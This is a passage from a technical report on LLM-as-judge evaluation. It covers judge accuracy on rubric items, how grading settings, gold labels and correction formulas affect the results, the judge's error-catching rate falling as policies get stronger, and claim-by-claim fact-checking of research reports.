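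Models produced all of these labels. Human annotators agreed with 85% of a sample of 160, so a judge that always sided with the humans would score only about 85%. The best judge on the hard set is o3, with 84.8%, but o3 helped to write the labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7% on the same set, but the selection process affected this score because Sonnet was one of the four judges whose disagreement defined the set. When four judges split on a yes-or-no question, at least one of them is wrong, so their average accuracy on the verdicts used to select the items could not have exceeded 75%.

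The next table gives plain accuracy on the easy and hard sets combined.

| Kind of item | Qwen3-235B | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of elements | 80.0 | 94.7 | 61.3 | 89.3 |
| Limits on quantity | 78.6 | 86.6 | 68.7 | 88.6 |
| Format and structure | 75.9 | 86.1 | 66.8 | 84.9 |
| Required content | 77.1 | 86.8 | 72.3 | 80.6 |
| Forbidden content | 80.4 | 87.8 | 71.4 | 83.9 |
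| Completion of a task | 73.5 | 86.6 | 66.3 | 72.4 |
| Persona | 71.1 | 81.6 | 72.0 | 77.6 |
| All items | 77.5 | 86.2 | 71.2 | 81.4 |

In Pan and colleagues' results, format and structure is about average in difficulty among all items, and o3-mini does better on it than on most other kinds. The paper calls it difficult for every judge because each one did worse on it than on form items in general. In RuVerBench, by contrast, format is easier than average.

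The selection process probably explains this. Most format items are obvious. A report has a summary or it doesn't, so four judges agree, and Pan's team discards the item. What remains are the disputed cases, along with loosely worded ones such as whether a text is "formatted as a travelogue video script". Peng's team kept the obvious items. A judge's score on an ordinary rubric's format items should therefore look more like the RuVerBench figures, with a small remainder that is as hard as anything else. (Low scores on persona may partly reflect the labels, since people also dispute items about style and quality.)

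Pan and colleagues suggest checking format with rules instead of a judge. A reasonable test of whether a rule can check an item is whether two programmers, given only the item, would write programs that return the same verdicts. They would for a word limit, valid JSON or a ban on the letter "e", but not for the travelogue script. Some items can be split between a model and a program. If a list must run from the oldest publication to the newest, a model can copy out the dates and a program can check their order. This is an easy improvement for a judge like GPT-4o, which was right on only 61% of items about order.

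### One item per call, strict prompts and repeated votes

A judge's accuracy also depends on how the evaluator uses it, so a test must use the same settings as the real grading. Peng and colleagues compared several settings with six judges on a fifth of RuVerBench. That fifth contains about 170 coding items, of which perhaps 29 have failing outputs. The overall score averages four kinds of item, so one changed verdict on a failing Tools output could move it by about 3 points. Only large or consistent differences between settings therefore deserve much weight.

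Accuracy changed most when judges had to decide several items in one call. On coding records, every judge lost accuracy with four or five items per call, often by more than 10 points. Kimi K2.6, which scored 84.3 on the full set one item at a time, lost 31 points with four items per call, which brought it close to chance. On research reports, the changes ranged from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3. Part of the loss may come from parsing failures, because the researchers assigned a random verdict when they could not parse a reply, and a reply that covers several items can fail to parse in more ways.

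Pan and colleagues also found an advantage for single items. GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 82.2% with one item per call and 70.4% with the whole list, and Qwen2.5-32B had 77.4% and 69.9%. Their benchmark exaggerates the difference because it includes only items that had produced disagreement when the whole list was read. GPT-4.1 was also one of the judges that labeled the easy set one item at a time. On the hard set, it gained only 4 points from seeing single items. Asking for reasons before the verdict improved both models by 7 to 9 points, whether they saw one item or the whole list.

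Whether a judge scores one item per call or the whole rubric at once seems to matter less for shorter texts. Rao and Callison-Burch tried both, mostly on texts of no more than about 1,100 words, and reached the same main conclusions. Separate calls cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as a single call. An evaluator can reasonably test both on short outputs and keep the cheaper one if the TNR doesn't drop, but one item per call is safer for long records.

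The effect of a strict prompt depended on the judge. Peng's strict prompt told the judge to reject an output if its compliance was implicit, ambiguous or partial. On coding records, it improved Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B by 8.5, but Kimi K2.6 did 9.2 points worse. The researchers conclude that weaker judges are more sensitive to prompts. Their results only loosely support this, since Kimi K2.6 was the strongest of the six judges on coding records and had one of the largest changes. More likely, strictness helps a judge that accepts too much and harms one that already rejects too much, but we can't confirm this without separate TPRs and TNRs.

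Repeated votes help only with errors that vary from one run to the next. If a judge has an 80% chance of being right about an item, a majority of three votes is right 90% of the time, and a majority of nine is right 98% of the time. If its chance is 40%, the same majorities are right 35% and 27% of the time. On coding records, Peng's team saw gains of up to 4.5 points from voting, mostly within the first three to five votes. On research reports, the gains never exceeded 1.2 points. GPT-OSS-120B lost 3.6 points with nine votes. It was usually wrong on about a fifth of the coding items, where a single vote was right only 10.5% of the time.

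### Whether a second judge can replace gold labels

A different model might catch errors that the first one misses. On RuVerBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 shared few errors, with an average overlap of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. Peng and colleagues found that the judges also differed in strictness. On coding records, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was more permissive and Claude Opus 4.7 was the strict one.

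This seems to conflict with the finding by Rao and Callison-Burch that other judges repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors. Part of the difference comes from what each team counted, since Jev's most confident errors are a small and unusual sample. A low overlap can also be well above chance. Suppose overlap means the errors two judges share, divided by all the errors that either makes. Two judges that are each wrong about 7% of the time would then overlap by about 4% if their errors were independent, and an overlap of 16% is four times that.

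A second judge is therefore useful for finding outputs for a person to check, but agreement between judges cannot replace a gold label. Rao and Callison-Burch found no setting in which the median verdict of a jury was significantly more accurate than the best single judge. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, studied panels of 5 to 17 models on five benchmarks and found that the majority was wrong on 19% to 37% of the items. Their risk score, which needs no labels, uses signs such as disagreement and sensitivity to small changes in the prompt. It identifies items on which the majority is wrong less often, but even in the half with the lowest risk scores, the majority was wrong on 6% to 24%, depending on the benchmark.

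### How many gold labels a judge can save

So far the gold labels have served to test the judge. An evaluator may also want to know how often the policy meets an item, and may hope that thousands of cheap verdicts can replace most of the labels. Raw verdicts give a biased answer. The checking judge in the earlier example, with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 80%, accepts 83% of outputs when 90% are good. The usual remedy is to measure this bias on a small labeled sample and remove it:

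estimated pass rate = share of unlabeled outputs that the judge accepts + average of (gold label − judge's verdict) on the labeled outputs

where a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The result is correct on average. But the correction has its own margin of error, which depends on the number of gold labels, and additional verdicts from the judge do nothing to reduce it.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a bound on how much a judge can reduce the need for gold labels. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels. Even with unlimited verdicts, n gold labels combined with the judge are equivalent to at most n / (1 − ρ²) gold labels without it. The paper also proves that ρ² cannot exceed one half when the judge's rate of agreement with the gold labels is at least one half but no higher than the policy's pass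 rate. Under that condition, the judge can at most halve the number of gold labels an evaluator needs, for example from 1,000 to 500.

For a rubric item, their condition means that the judge is no more accurate than passing every response would be. The checking judge meets this condition, since its accuracy is 89% and the pass rate is 90%. Its ρ² is 0.31, so using it with 1,000 gold labels is about as informative as having 1,450 gold labels without it.

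The limit comes from the judge's wrong rejections, which can be identified only with gold labels. In a more favorable example, 100 of 1,000 outputs are bad, and a judge rejects all of them along with 100 good ones. This narrows the search for bad outputs to a fifth of the total, but half of the rejections are wrong. With this judge, each gold label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge, and the figure approaches two as failures become rarer.

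In practice the savings were smaller. Dorner and colleagues tested judges on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench, a comparison of chatbot answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged Llama-2-7B, a far weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped a little.

They also showed that a judge can rank policies backward. If each question has two possible answers and every policy is right whenever the judge is, a better policy scores lower, because it correctly answers more of the questions the judge gets wrong and the judge marks those answers as errors. To correct such scores, an evaluator needs the judge's error rates for each policy. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates these rates from a small labeled set.

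The limit of two applies when judging is about as hard as doing the task. If an item is easier to check, the judge can save more labels. For example, if the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the policy, the limit rises to eight. High agreement with the gold labels does not guarantee any saving. If 95% of the outputs are good, a judge that accepts 95% of them at random saves no labels, even though it agrees with the gold labels 90.5% of the time and its average verdict equals the true pass rate.

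## Testing whether the judge still catches errors when the policy gets stronger

A measured TNR holds only for the policy whose outputs were tested. A stronger policy can make different mistakes, even if the rubric, judge and prompt stay the same. If the judge misses those mistakes, it can no longer verify an item it used to verify, and the policy's scores go up.

### Better models make less visible mistakes

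The main evidence comes from *Variation in Verification*, in which Zhou, Xu and colleagues tested 15 models on 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and language reasoning. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered every problem 64 times and judged a sample of answers from all 15. Judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict and did not see the reference answers. The researchers used those reference answers to calculate a TPR and a TNR for every pairing of judge and policy.

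Problem difficulty mainly affected the TPR, while policy strength mainly affected the TNR. When Qwen2.5-72B judged mathematics answers, its TNR was 68% on those by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% on those by Qwen3-32B. The researchers calculated these rates on problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so harder problems don't explain the fall. The judge was better at mathematics than Llama-3.1-8B and worse than Qwen3-32B, so it was a weaker judge in this report's sense only when it graded Qwen3-32B.

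In one example, two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the question is how likely their sum is to be even. The answer is 26/36, since both can pick an odd prime (25 ways) or both can pick 2 (one way). Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, then added them all up and concluded that an odd sum was impossible, which contradicted its own list. Qwen2.5-72B, the judge, identified the contradiction and worked out the right answer. GPT-4o claimed early on that both numbers had to be odd, reasoned correctly from there and got 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B repeated this claim and accepted the answer, even though it had solved the same problem correctly when judging Llama's answer.

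To see whether this was typical, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic slips and missing conclusions. It found fewer in the answers of better models. This supports the explanation, although GPT-4.1-mini is itself a judge and may have missed more in well-written answers.

The TNR also fell with stronger policies when the judge was the much larger Qwen3-235B or a model that reasons at length, and when the judge was prompted to solve the problem first. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a new prompt or a somewhat better judge to prevent the drop.

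These problems all resemble Expertise items, since the judge has to solve at least part of the task. The results provide little evidence about Reading items. A missing summary is unlikely to become harder to notice as the policy improves.

### Where a better judge hardly helps

On hard problems, a judge often rejects correct answers because it gets the problem wrong itself. *Checking the Checkers* reports that 49.0% of correct answers were rejected in the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Zhou and colleagues found that 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections on hard problems contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution.

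On the hard problems, a more capable judge was barely better at judging. Among mathematics problems that the models solved only 20–30% of the time on average, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 70% as judges. On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose almost in a straight line with the judge's ability. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracies differed by about 10 points, so a judge that can solve a problem evidently may still miss someone else's mistake.

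A judge can do worse than chance. Suppose a question has three options, and the judge always picks a wrong one and rejects any answer that differs from its own. It then rejects every correct answer and accepts half of the wrong ones, if those are evenly split between the two wrong options. Its TPR is 0%, its TNR is 50% and its balanced accuracy is 25%. The researchers gave this explanation for the scores below 50% that they saw on hard language problems.

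Replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the judge also helped less as the policies improved. On language reasoning, both judges caught fewer than half of the errors made by the strongest policy in this comparison, and Qwen2.5-7B caught slightly more than GPT-4o. Switching to a moderately better judge when the policy improves may therefore help very little.

### Whether the pattern holds for newer models

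Newer models have since replaced all of these. The closest thing to a 2026 replication is *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which measures how well an explanation helps a reader decide whether an answer is right. The study used seven policies, including Grok-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. The readers were three inexpensive models, including Claude Haiku 4.5. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to cases the readers got right and cases they got wrong without the explanation.

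On all five benchmarks, the most accurate policies tended to have some of the lowest scores, mainly because of losses on wrong answers. Training can have a similar effect within one model. When developers trained Tulu 3.1 8B on preferences between answers, the readers' accuracy on its least obvious wrong answers to school math problems fell from 72% to 60%.

These results agree with the earlier ones but are less well controlled. Each benchmark contributed only 200 questions, so a policy that is 95% accurate leaves about ten wrong answers to judge. Those ten are probably on unusually difficult questions, and the score only partly corrects for that. In a small test, 19 students judged answers correctly 83.6% of the time without an explanation and 80.9% with one, which gives little reason to think that explanations help people.

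*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports more encouraging results from using the strongest models of the previous half-year to judge 16 newer ones. The judges' verdicts predicted the newer models' performance much better when they compared two answers than when they scored each answer separately. Using the second- or third-strongest judge made little difference. A slightly outdated judge can apparently still rank better models, perhaps because a second answer makes errors in the first easier to notice. But a yes-or-no rubric item requires judging one output on its own, which is the kind of judgment that worked less well.

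### Why the scores do not reveal the problem

The example below uses the two TNRs for Qwen2.5-72B. The TPR of 95% and the policies' shares of right answers are assumed. The last column shows what would have happened if the judge had stayed as good at catching errors.

| | Weaker policy | Stronger policy | Stronger policy, if the TNR had not fallen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers (assumed) | 40% | 70% | 70% |
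| TPR (assumed) | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| TNR | 68% | 17% | 68% |
| Answers that the judge accepts | 57% | 91% | 76% |
| Wrong answers before judging | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 34% | 27% | 13% |
| Judge's plain accuracy | 79% | 72% | 87% |

With the weaker policy, 60% of all answers are wrong, compared with 34% of the answers the judge accepts. With the stronger policy, the figures are 30% and 27%, so the judge has almost stopped being useful. An evaluator who looks only at the judge's scores sees the share of accepted answers rise from 57% to 91%, as one would hope with a stronger policy. Even checking the judge against gold labels can mislead, because its accuracy falls by only 7 points.

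An evaluator who knows both error rates can work back from the accepted share to the true pass rate. If p is the true pass rate, then

accepted share = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR)

and solving for p gives

estimated pass rate = (accepted share + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

The formula comes from epidemiology, where it is used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges. For the stronger policy, it gives (0.914 + 0.17 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.17 − 1) = 0.084 / 0.12 = 70%, the correct value.

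The small denominator makes the estimate sensitive to measurement error. Dividing by 0.12 turns a one-point error in the accepted share into an error of about 8 points in the estimate. With the weaker policy, where the denominator is 0.63, the same error moves the estimate by 1.6 points. The TNR has to be measured just as precisely. If the evaluator measured it as 20% instead of 17%, the estimate would be 76%, and at 14% it would be 60%.

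The formula can also give impossible results. If this judge accepted every answer in a batch, the estimated pass rate would be 142%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a real case in which a judge of customer transactions reported no failures, and concludes that nobody could put a limit on the true failure rate without human labels.

Like the correction in the previous section, this one needs new gold labels when the policy changes, because the judge's TPR and TNR may change too. In the example, reusing the old TNR of 68% would give an estimated accuracy of 94% for a policy that is right 70% of the time.

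In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured Mistral Large's error rates when judging Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions, then used those rates to correct the judge's verdicts on Gemma 3 12B. The correction lowered the estimate of Gemma's accuracy from 70% to 24%, while the true figure was 77%. It made Gemma appear 33 points less accurate than Qwen, when Gemma was 5 points more accurate.

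In this case the main cause was the judge's TPR, which fell from 99% on Qwen's answers to 75% on Gemma's. A second judge had the same TPR on Gemma's answers, so the drop may be due to the answers rather than the judge. Fiedler removed each final answer before judging, and some of Gemma's responses may have contained little else. An evaluator who re-tested only the TNR would have missed the drop. A weighted version of the previous section's correction, with gold labels for Gemma's own answers, gave 81%.

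### How long a trained judge stays accurate

Many evaluators train a small judge for their own task on examples from the policies available at the time. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested how well such judges evaluate answers from later policies. They trained three models with 8 to 24 billion parameters to pick the correct one of two answers to competition mathematics problems. Both answers came from the same policy, so the judge could not rely on differences in style between policies. The older policies solved 17–26% of the problems and the newer ones 42–50%. A verdict counted as correct only if the judge chose the right answer both when it was shown first and when it was shown second.

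The researchers trained three models as judges in three ways each, producing nine judges. All nine judges trained on the older policies' answers were less accurate on the newer policies' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. The same three models also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points without training as judges, so specialized training is not the only cause. Retraining on the newer answers improved every judge's accuracy on them, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. It changed accuracy on the older answers by between −3.3 and +2.1 points, so an evaluator can usually replace the old judge with the retrained one.

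These losses are far smaller than the fall from 68% to 17%. The gap between the policies was probably narrower, and comparing a right answer with a wrong one is easier than judging a single answer. The losses also depended on the subject. They ranged from 0.1 to 1.8 points on MMLU-Pro, whose multiple-choice questions rely more on knowledge.

Singh and colleagues also found that judges did better on questions from their training set, even when the answers were new. For one judge the difference was 10 points. Anyone who retrains a judge should therefore test it on questions it has not seen, or the test will overstate how much the retraining helped.

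### Whether a judge must be able to answer the question

A judge's own score on the task is much easier to measure than its TNR, so it would be a convenient predictor of TNR. The two are related across models. In *Variation in Verification*, models that solved more problems generally had higher balanced accuracy as judges.

For a single question, the relationship is less clear. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 judges, comparing how well each graded answers to questions it could answer and to questions it could not. The paper measured grading by F1 score, which combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the judge accepts. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 91 on questions it had answered correctly and 35 on the others. The other judges had large gaps too.

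Much of the gap comes from how hard the questions are, not from how well the judge checks answers. Questions that a judge answers correctly tend to be easy, so the policy usually gets them right too. Suppose 90% of the policy's answers are right on the easy questions and 20% on the hard ones. A judge that accepts every answer would get an F1 score of 95 on the easy questions and 33 on the hard ones. The share of answers the actual judges accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were right. When Lin and colleagues analyzed right and wrong answers separately, they found only a weak link between answering a question correctly and correctly judging an answer to it.

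Two 2026 studies suggest that the link is real but incomplete. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that a model was 15.5 points less accurate as a judge on requests where it could not repair a bad response without a user's feedback. On the other hand, *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 could avoid a kind of error in its own work and still miss it in others'. Faulty reasoning and faulty structure accounted for 30% of the failures in its own proofs, but for 88% of the invalid proofs that it wrongly accepted as a judge. (Part of that difference may simply reflect how common such errors were in the proofs it judged.)

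A judge's own score on the task is therefore useful mainly as a warning. A judge that cannot do the task is likely to fail on Expertise items, but an evaluator still has to measure the true negative rate (TNR) of a judge that can.

### A procedure for re-testing

An evaluator can look for a falling TNR before it does damage by testing the judge on a ladder of policies, from weak to strong:

1. Choose about four models. One should be clearly worse than the judge at the task, one about as good, one the current policy, and one the strongest model available, as a preview of the next policy. Give them all the same tasks.
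2. Collect about 50 failing outputs from each model for each kind of item, with gold labels. Tasks with known answers make this cheaper, as long as the judge doesn't see the answers.
3. Run the judge with the settings used in real grading, and plot its TNR for each kind of item against the strength of the model.
4. Measure the TPR on good outputs from the same models.
5. Retire any kind of item whose TNR on the current policy falls below a threshold set in advance.

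The failing outputs should be the models' own mistakes, not planted ones. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) makes this point about any judge that filters a model's output. A judge may catch another model's errors and still miss the ones this model tends to make. Labeling takes more work for stronger models because they fail less often. With 50 failures per model, a difference of about 20 points between two models is clearly more than chance. That sample is too small to detect the losses that Singh and colleagues measured, but it is easily enough to detect a fall from 68% to 17%.

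The TNR on tasks that every model sometimes fails shows whether the errors themselves have become harder to catch. The correction formula needs the TNR on the policy's ordinary mix of failures instead, because a strong policy fails mostly on hard tasks.

Each kind of item needs its own curve because judges lose accuracy unevenly. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a test of judges on research agents, found that several frontier models detected badly structured tool calls fairly easily but often missed claims the evidence didn't support. A Reading item, such as whether a summary is present, is a good control. If its TNR falls along with that of the other items, the cause is probably general, such as longer outputs or careless labels.

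A TNR threshold of 60% is a reasonable default. If the TPR is 95% and the policy is right 70% of the time, a TNR of about 61% halves the share of wrong answers, from 30% of all outputs to 15% of those the judge accepts. Near that point, a one-point error in the accepted share moves the corrected estimate by less than 2 points. To allow for chance, the evaluator can require the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above 60%, so the judge must reject at least 37 of 50 failing outputs. The threshold should be much higher where a missed error could hurt someone.

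Other prompts are worth trying before an item is retired. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B found all but 3 of the errors in 140 faulty proofs using a set of 12 prompts, although no single prompt found as many. The prompts had been tuned on those same proofs, so the result probably overstates how well they would work on others. Combining prompts also increases false alarms. If each of 12 prompts wrongly flagged 5% of sound proofs, independently of the others, together they would wrongly flag 46%. Where a reference answer exists, supplying it is often a better remedy.

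Retiring an item removes the judge's verdict on it from the score but keeps the requirement. The evaluator can have a person check the item on a sample of outputs and report those results separately. The evaluator also needs to recalculate earlier scores without the item so that the new policy's total is comparable with the old one's.

The test needs repeating whenever the policy changes. A policy that trains on the judge's verdicts keeps changing during training, so one test beforehand is not enough.

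## Factual accuracy

The rubric item "The report is factually accurate" combines at least five questions, and a weaker judge can answer only some of them.

| Question | Example from the database report | What the judge needs | Can a weaker judge answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the text state a given fact? | It gives the median write latency as 14 milliseconds | The report and the fact | Usually |
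| Does the cited source support the sentence? | The vendor's manual says that backups are encrypted | The cited document | Often, with the document |
| Is the claim true according to findable sources? | The vendor has ended support for version 4 | A search tool, and a sense of which sources to trust | Sometimes |
| Is the claim true if no source settles it? | The new database will halve the number of outages | Expertise, or evidence that doesn't exist yet | No |
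| Do true claims leave a false impression? | The report praises fast reads to a company that mostly writes | An idea of what the reader will conclude | Rarely |

A judge can check whether a report states a given fact just by reading the report, and the Facts items in RuVerBench require only this. The other questions require something from outside the report. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) ranks eight kinds of check by how well a pass guarantees the truth and how hard a pass is to fake. Checking against sources ranks fourth, below formal proofs, executable tests and physical experiments, and a model's own opinion ranks last.

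A judge can easily confuse whether a source supports a claim with whether the claim is true. A report may cite an irrelevant page for a true claim, or accurately repeat a source's error. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark of research reports, therefore has the judge give separate verdicts on the citation and the claim. If the cited page doesn't support the claim, the citation fails even when other evidence shows that the claim is true.

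### How claim-by-claim checking works

Most current systems follow a pattern set by FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024). FActScore broke model-written biographies into short facts and measured the share that a fixed source, Wikipedia, supported. SAFE searched Google for evidence instead. The full procedure has five steps:

1. *Split the text into claims.* "The database launched in 2019 and has 4,000 customers" becomes two claims, so a correct date can't hide a wrong number.
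2. *Make each claim self-contained.* "It doubled the next year" needs a subject and a year. If the judge fills them in wrongly, it checks a claim that the report never made.
3. *Choose the claims worth checking.* Opinions and advice have no evidence to find.
4. *Retrieve evidence* from the cited source, a search engine or a private record.
5. *Decide* whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open.

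The final verdicts of a fact-checking tool don't show errors made in its first steps, such as splitting the text into claims. *GANDR* (2026) describes a tool that audits the citations in legal answers. The tool flagged 87.5% of the claims that two law-trained annotators thought needed attention, and 80.2% of its flags were justified. But the annotators saw only the tool's own list of claims, so a false claim that the tool dropped while splitting the text would not have counted as a miss.

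*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this by checking whole sentences and reading the full report for context. A sentence fails if any part of it lacks support. Checking whole sentences loses fewer claims, but the reader can't tell which part of a sentence failed.

### How many errors a checker finds in a long report

Suppose a report makes 120 claims, 6 of them false, and a checker accepts 95% of true claims (its TPR) and flags 80% of false ones (its TNR). On average, it flags 4.8 of the false claims and 5.7 of the 114 true ones, so more than half of its flags are on true claims. If its errors are independent, it has about a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of catching all six false claims.

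The checker is even less useful for a single yes-or-no item such as "The report contains no false claims". If all 120 claims were true, it would flag about six of them. Its chance of flagging none is 0.95¹²⁰, or about 0.2%, so almost every fully accurate report would fail the item. The flags are much more useful to a person, who can read the 10 or so flagged claims instead of all 120 and see four fifths of the errors.

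Here too, a falling TNR can look like progress because the checker flags fewer claims. If the TNR dropped to 40% on a stronger policy's six errors, the checker would flag about 8 claims instead of 10.

Real checkers often do worse than the one in this example. Huang and colleagues tested several on 621 claims from 15 research reports. Their own system, DeepFact-Eval, searches for documents, summarizes them and then asks detailed follow-up questions about each one. The table applies each checker's error rates to the 120-claim report. The TNRs are approximate because they are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

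| Checker | Accuracy | TPR | TNR | True claims flagged, of 114 | False claims flagged, of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, with GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | 41% | 80% | 68 | 4.8 |
| GPT-Researcher, with GPT-4.1 | 69.1% | 99% | 22% | 1 | 1.3 |
| DeepFact-Eval, with GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 88% | 76% | 13 | 4.6 |
| The same, 10 claims at a time | 76.3% | 89% | 56% | 13 | 3.4 |
| DeepFact-Eval, with Qwen3-32B | 72.5% | 77% | 66% | 27 | 4.0 |
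| DeepFact-Eval, with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 92% | 80% | 9 | 4.8 |

GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, is more accurate than SAFE but catches barely a fifth of the unsupported claims. It tends to accept a source as support if the source is on the right topic. SAFE reads only the snippets in search results and often rejects a claim because it found no evidence, so its high true negative rate (TNR) comes in large part from rejecting most claims, supported or not.

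Checking ten related claims together cuts the cost from $1.16 to $0.21 per claim, or from about $139 to $25 for the whole report. Accuracy falls by 7 points and the true negative rate (TNR) by about 20. The researchers describe the loss of quality as minor, but the TNR matters more than accuracy to anyone who wants to find errors. Replacing GPT-4.1 with the open model Qwen3-32B also lowers both rates by 10 points or more, so even with a search tool, the judge needs to be capable.

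These rates may not hold for an ordinary report. The researchers deliberately sampled important and risky claims, and "unsupported" includes claims that the evidence leaves open. About half of the unsupported claims were planted errors.

Human experts also did badly at first. Researchers with PhD-level knowledge checked reports in their own fields and correctly judged only 60.8% of the hidden test claims, which had known answers. About four fifths of these claims were false, so rejecting every claim would have scored about 80%. The experts must have accepted many of the false ones. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over three further rounds, in which they reviewed the verdicts and evidence of increasingly capable agents.

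Gold labels for facts need particular care. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 14 fact-checking benchmarks and found that about 16% of the data was ambiguous or mislabeled, enough to change which models ranked highest.

### Whether the cited source supports the sentence

The easiest thing to check about a citation is whether the source exists. In *CiteAudit* (2026), annotators searched scholarly databases for each reference and compared its title, authors, venue and year with the record they found. A weaker judge with access to the same databases can do most of this, and a program can do much of it. The check is worth making, since a public database listed 2,292 court cases involving invented or suspect AI content by November 2026, according to *GauntletScore* (2026).

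A real source may still not support the sentence that cites it. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports and then fetched the cited pages. For the frontier models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported the cited facts only 39% to 77% of the time. A judge that checks only whether the link works and the page is relevant will therefore accept many unsupported sentences.

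Support seemed to fall with more searching. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, it dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Links and topics looked as good as before. The researchers suggest that the models mixed up facts from too many sources.

The method may account for part of the fall. The software compared a sentence with each of its citations separately, so a sentence that needed two sources together could fail both comparisons. It also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the citation may not have been meant to support. A model gave the verdicts, and the team calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the gap between how often a cited page was relevant and how often it supported the sentence.

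Judges also differ from people on what counts as support. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared a model judge with experts on computer science reports. The judge and the experts agreed 75% of the time on whether a citation at least partly supported its claim, but only 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support. The judge was usually more lenient than the experts, so it would tend to miss unsupported claims.

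The judge in that benchmark also relies on excerpts provided by the research systems it grades. If a system provides only a title, the citation can still earn half credit. An evaluator who uses these excerpts should at least have a program confirm that they appear in the source, because otherwise the policy can make up the excerpt as well as the claim.

Even with the right document, a judge can find it hard to decide whether the document supports a claim. *GauntletScore* reports results from LLM-AggreFact, a public leaderboard for checking claims against a supplied text. On the leaderboard's full-length articles, the best score was 76.45 and the next best was 70.1. The six systems with the highest averages across the whole leaderboard scored between 63.9 and 67.8 on these articles.

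High averages on such tests partly reflect easy examples. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) finds that LLM-AggreFact mostly tests whether a judge can locate direct evidence. The most common error there was being misled by shared wording, as when a source uses the same words as the claim but says something different. On scientific claims, the most common error was rejecting a claim because the source didn't state every part of it explicitly. The same judge can therefore be too lenient on general texts and too strict on technical ones.

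*Time to REFLECT* tested whether judges notice such failures in the work of research agents. It planted one fault in a copy of a record or report and had the judge score the original and the copy separately. The judge succeeded only if it gave the original a strictly higher score. The best overall success rates were 45.7% for reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for final reports.

Random guessing would score below 50% on this test because ties count as failures. A single fault in a long report may also be too small to change its rating on a 1-to-5 scale. The differences between kinds of fault are more informative. In records of tool use, GPT-5.4 detected 10 of 11 cases where the agent had picked the wrong tool, but only 20 of 54 where a claim had the wrong source or no basis in the retrieved evidence. In final reports, evidence problems were not consistently the hardest to detect.

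Judging a report in pieces raised GPT-5.4's score on final reports from 38.0% to 55.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 32.5% to 56.9%. This supports checking one claim at a time, although the judges still missed more than 40% of the faults.

### What a judge knows without a source

Without a source, a judge has to rely on what it learned in training, which can sometimes be enough to verify a fact it could not have recalled. Davidson and colleagues asked frontier models about real stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score only half the time. When shown a score, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

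Suppose two reports give different scores for the same game, and one is right. At those rates, the judge accepts only the right one about 70% of the time, both about 10%, and neither about 18%.

Verification worked best for facts that many texts mention, such as recent stock prices. The models did not become reliable on any year's lottery numbers, which few texts repeat. Longer reasoning did not improve verification overall.

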